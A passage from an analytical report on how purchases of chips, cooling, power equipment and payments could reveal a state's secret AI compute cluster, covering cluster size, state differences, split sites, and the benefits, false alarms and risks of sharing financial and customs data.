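| Large chillers or cooling towers for a small building | Medium | Weak | The heat suggests computing or an unusual industrial process |
| Vacuum pumps, corrosion-resistant valves and gauges | Weak | Weak | Chip factories and laboratories buy the same models |
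| Carbon fiber or precision lathes | Weak | Weak | Aircraft makers and ordinary workshops need them |
| Turbines, transformers, switchgear and generators | Weak | Weak | Any large user or producer of electricity may buy them |

Only a finished centrifuge part is strong evidence of both activity and concealment. With AI goods, the analyst has to judge from the buyer's behavior whether anyone is hiding the cluster. A false end-user statement would raise the concealment grade in any row, but linking the buyer to a government requires separate evidence, such as a payment from a ministry or an engineer's connection with a military laboratory.

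Even purchases of common goods can help indicate nuclear activity in specific cases. According to Versino and colleagues, a list of goods for monitoring Iraq includes items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had removed from its control lists because they had become too common. Learning that a factory bought pumps helps an investigator who already suspects it, even though a worldwide search for pump buyers would be hopeless.

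### How the size of the cluster matters

Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest unhidden cluster that can be found at about 10,000 H100e, a limit that depends chiefly on satellites. They can't rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin. It rests on an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data center above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they relied on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also say the range of possible concealment is very uncertain.

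Their estimate covers more than purchases, but shrinking a cluster also weakens purchase evidence. Smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer public records, and more lawful projects resemble them. If 1,000 lawful projects a year looked like the smaller cluster, instead of 100, the chance in the earlier example would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. Projects outside AI also buy similar power equipment. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each.

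Accelerator purchases lose less of their value as evidence when clusters shrink, because a chip has the same serial number in a facility of any size. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new chips from the factory to keep working for smaller clusters. But Astral Codex Ten describes a point at which academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI. Rivals could then no longer trust an agreement, because anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

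### How the state matters

A purchase is stronger evidence of a secret cluster in a country with few lawful ones. Suppose an analyst gives each of two countries a 5 percent chance of equipping a secret 100 MW cluster this year. Companies equip one lawful cluster of that size in the first country and 40 in the second. If the analyst finds a set of equipment for one cluster and can't tell who it is for, the chance that it is for a secret cluster is about 5 percent in the first country and about 0.1 percent in the second. A state that wanted cover could invite foreign cloud companies to build clusters on its territory.

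An importing state also has less control over the evidence, because its accelerators come from a few foreign designers whose governments can demand the sales records and compare them with known data centers. The state's best protection is to buy accelerators openly for a real data center and later take some from it.

A state that makes its own accelerators can keep nearly all of these records inside the country. ChinaTalk describes China's total computing power as an unanswered question, so foreign analysts can't simply compare total supply with declared use and look for a gap large enough to be a secret cluster.

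A secret program that used Chinese chips would have to take them from a limited supply. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* names chip manufacturing as a main bottleneck and reports that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely primarily on Nvidia. If the secret program's engineers insisted on Nvidia chips, the program would have to import them or take them from a Chinese company that already had some.

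Some states could also avoid the power purchases. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A country that builds such reactors might power the larger cluster without buying a gas turbine or asking for a grid connection, and suppliers of reactor parts would assume the parts were for the navy.

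### One large site or many small ones

Dividing a cluster makes each order smaller and more ordinary, but it creates more sites that could be exposed. If each of 20 sites has an independent 2 percent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 33 percent. In the extreme case that MIRI considers, small groups of chips train one model over the internet. The network would have tens of thousands of nodes, and technicians would have to visit each one to set it up and maintain it. MIRI argues that a state could not be sure that none of the technicians would talk. Even if each node had only a 0.1 percent chance of exposure, at least one of 10,000 nodes would almost certainly be exposed.

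However, inspectors who found one node would still need messages, payments or network traffic that connected it to the others. A room with a dozen accelerators has many innocent explanations, and MIRI accepts that an operator could deny doing anything wrong. The sites' risks of exposure are also not really independent, since a single contractor could protect many sites by being careful or expose them all by being careless.

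Whether purchases reveal a state program depends mostly on who handles the orders. Twenty buyers who each order 28 racks look like 20 modest companies. If they all use the same distributor or cooling engineer, that distributor or engineer can add up the orders, as the vacuum-pump maker's headquarters did. A state could prevent this by using separate suppliers, but more companies would then hold part of the evidence, and investigators could combine their records to find the pattern.

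### Joining supplier reports with payment records

Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments require banks to flag large or unusual purchases of specialized AI hardware, watch payments to known chipmakers, and compare the payments with customs data. They point to the suspicious activity reports that American banks already file. In the early 2010s, one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme and resulted in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million.

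Financial intelligence has had less attention than chip registries. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and only two include financial intelligence.

Combining bank, supplier and customs records would help, because a bank often doesn't know what a payment is for and a supplier may not know who financed the buyer. Together, the records could show that a small trading company bought $200 million of servers with money from a state-owned firm and sent them to a country where it has no building.

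Many organizations would have to share data:

| Who holds the records | What they would add | Why they might refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and server makers | Serial numbers, models, first buyers | The records reveal prices and customers to rivals |
| Distributors and resellers | Later buyers and delivery addresses | Some profit from careless sales |
| Makers of CDUs, switches and optics | Signs of where a cluster is going up | Customers expect confidentiality |
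| Banks | The payer and the source of the money | Privacy law limits what they can share |
| Customs offices | Routes, declared goods and weights | Governments may not trust one another |

Resellers are the most important gap in tracing purchases, because manufacturers' records often don't show who bought from the reseller. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that US rules on tracing end users still have enforcement gaps and calls for stricter, consistently enforced checks on intermediaries.

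Product names would also be a problem, because a supplier's model number, a bank's payment note and a customs code don't match automatically. The IAEA faced a similar problem, and Versino and colleagues describe a tool that links the items in the *Physical Model* to export control lists and to the roughly 5,000 product groups in the international customs system. Building a table like this for AI equipment would be easier than getting access to the records.

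The number of false alarms would depend on how strict the rules were. Suppose banks check every payment of $10 million for AI hardware. Nvidia's data-center business takes in about $430 billion a year at its latest quarterly rate, which would make 43,000 such payments before counting resales. If 1 percent looked unusual, investigators would get 430 alarms a year. Spending ten working days on each would occupy about 20 people full-time, and in most years there might be no secret state cluster to find.

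Checking payment records against data center records could reduce the number of flagged buyers. If only one in 20 flagged buyers also had no known data center, about 22 would remain. But the two warning signs often occur together, because dealers make unusual payments and also lack data centers. If dealers were half of the flagged buyers, at least 215 would remain. Investigators would then need records of what the dealers did with the chips.

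Some of those alarms would be real smuggling cases, so investigating them would be useful even if none exposed a state program. A program could try to avoid the alarms by splitting its payments among front companies. The larger cluster's $3.2 billion would take 320 payments of $10 million each, and every additional company would need a bank account, an owner and a plausible business.

Wasil and colleagues classify financial and customs monitoring as methods that don't need the suspected state's consent. That is true when the supplier or the bank is abroad. If a state program pays a domestic factory through a domestic bank, foreign investigators would have to get the records from someone inside the country.

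A shared database would also create risks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. A government with every chipmaker's customer list could use it to help its own companies. Companies could reduce this risk by searching their own files for a suspicious buyer and handing over only the matches, but investigators would then need to know which names to ask about.
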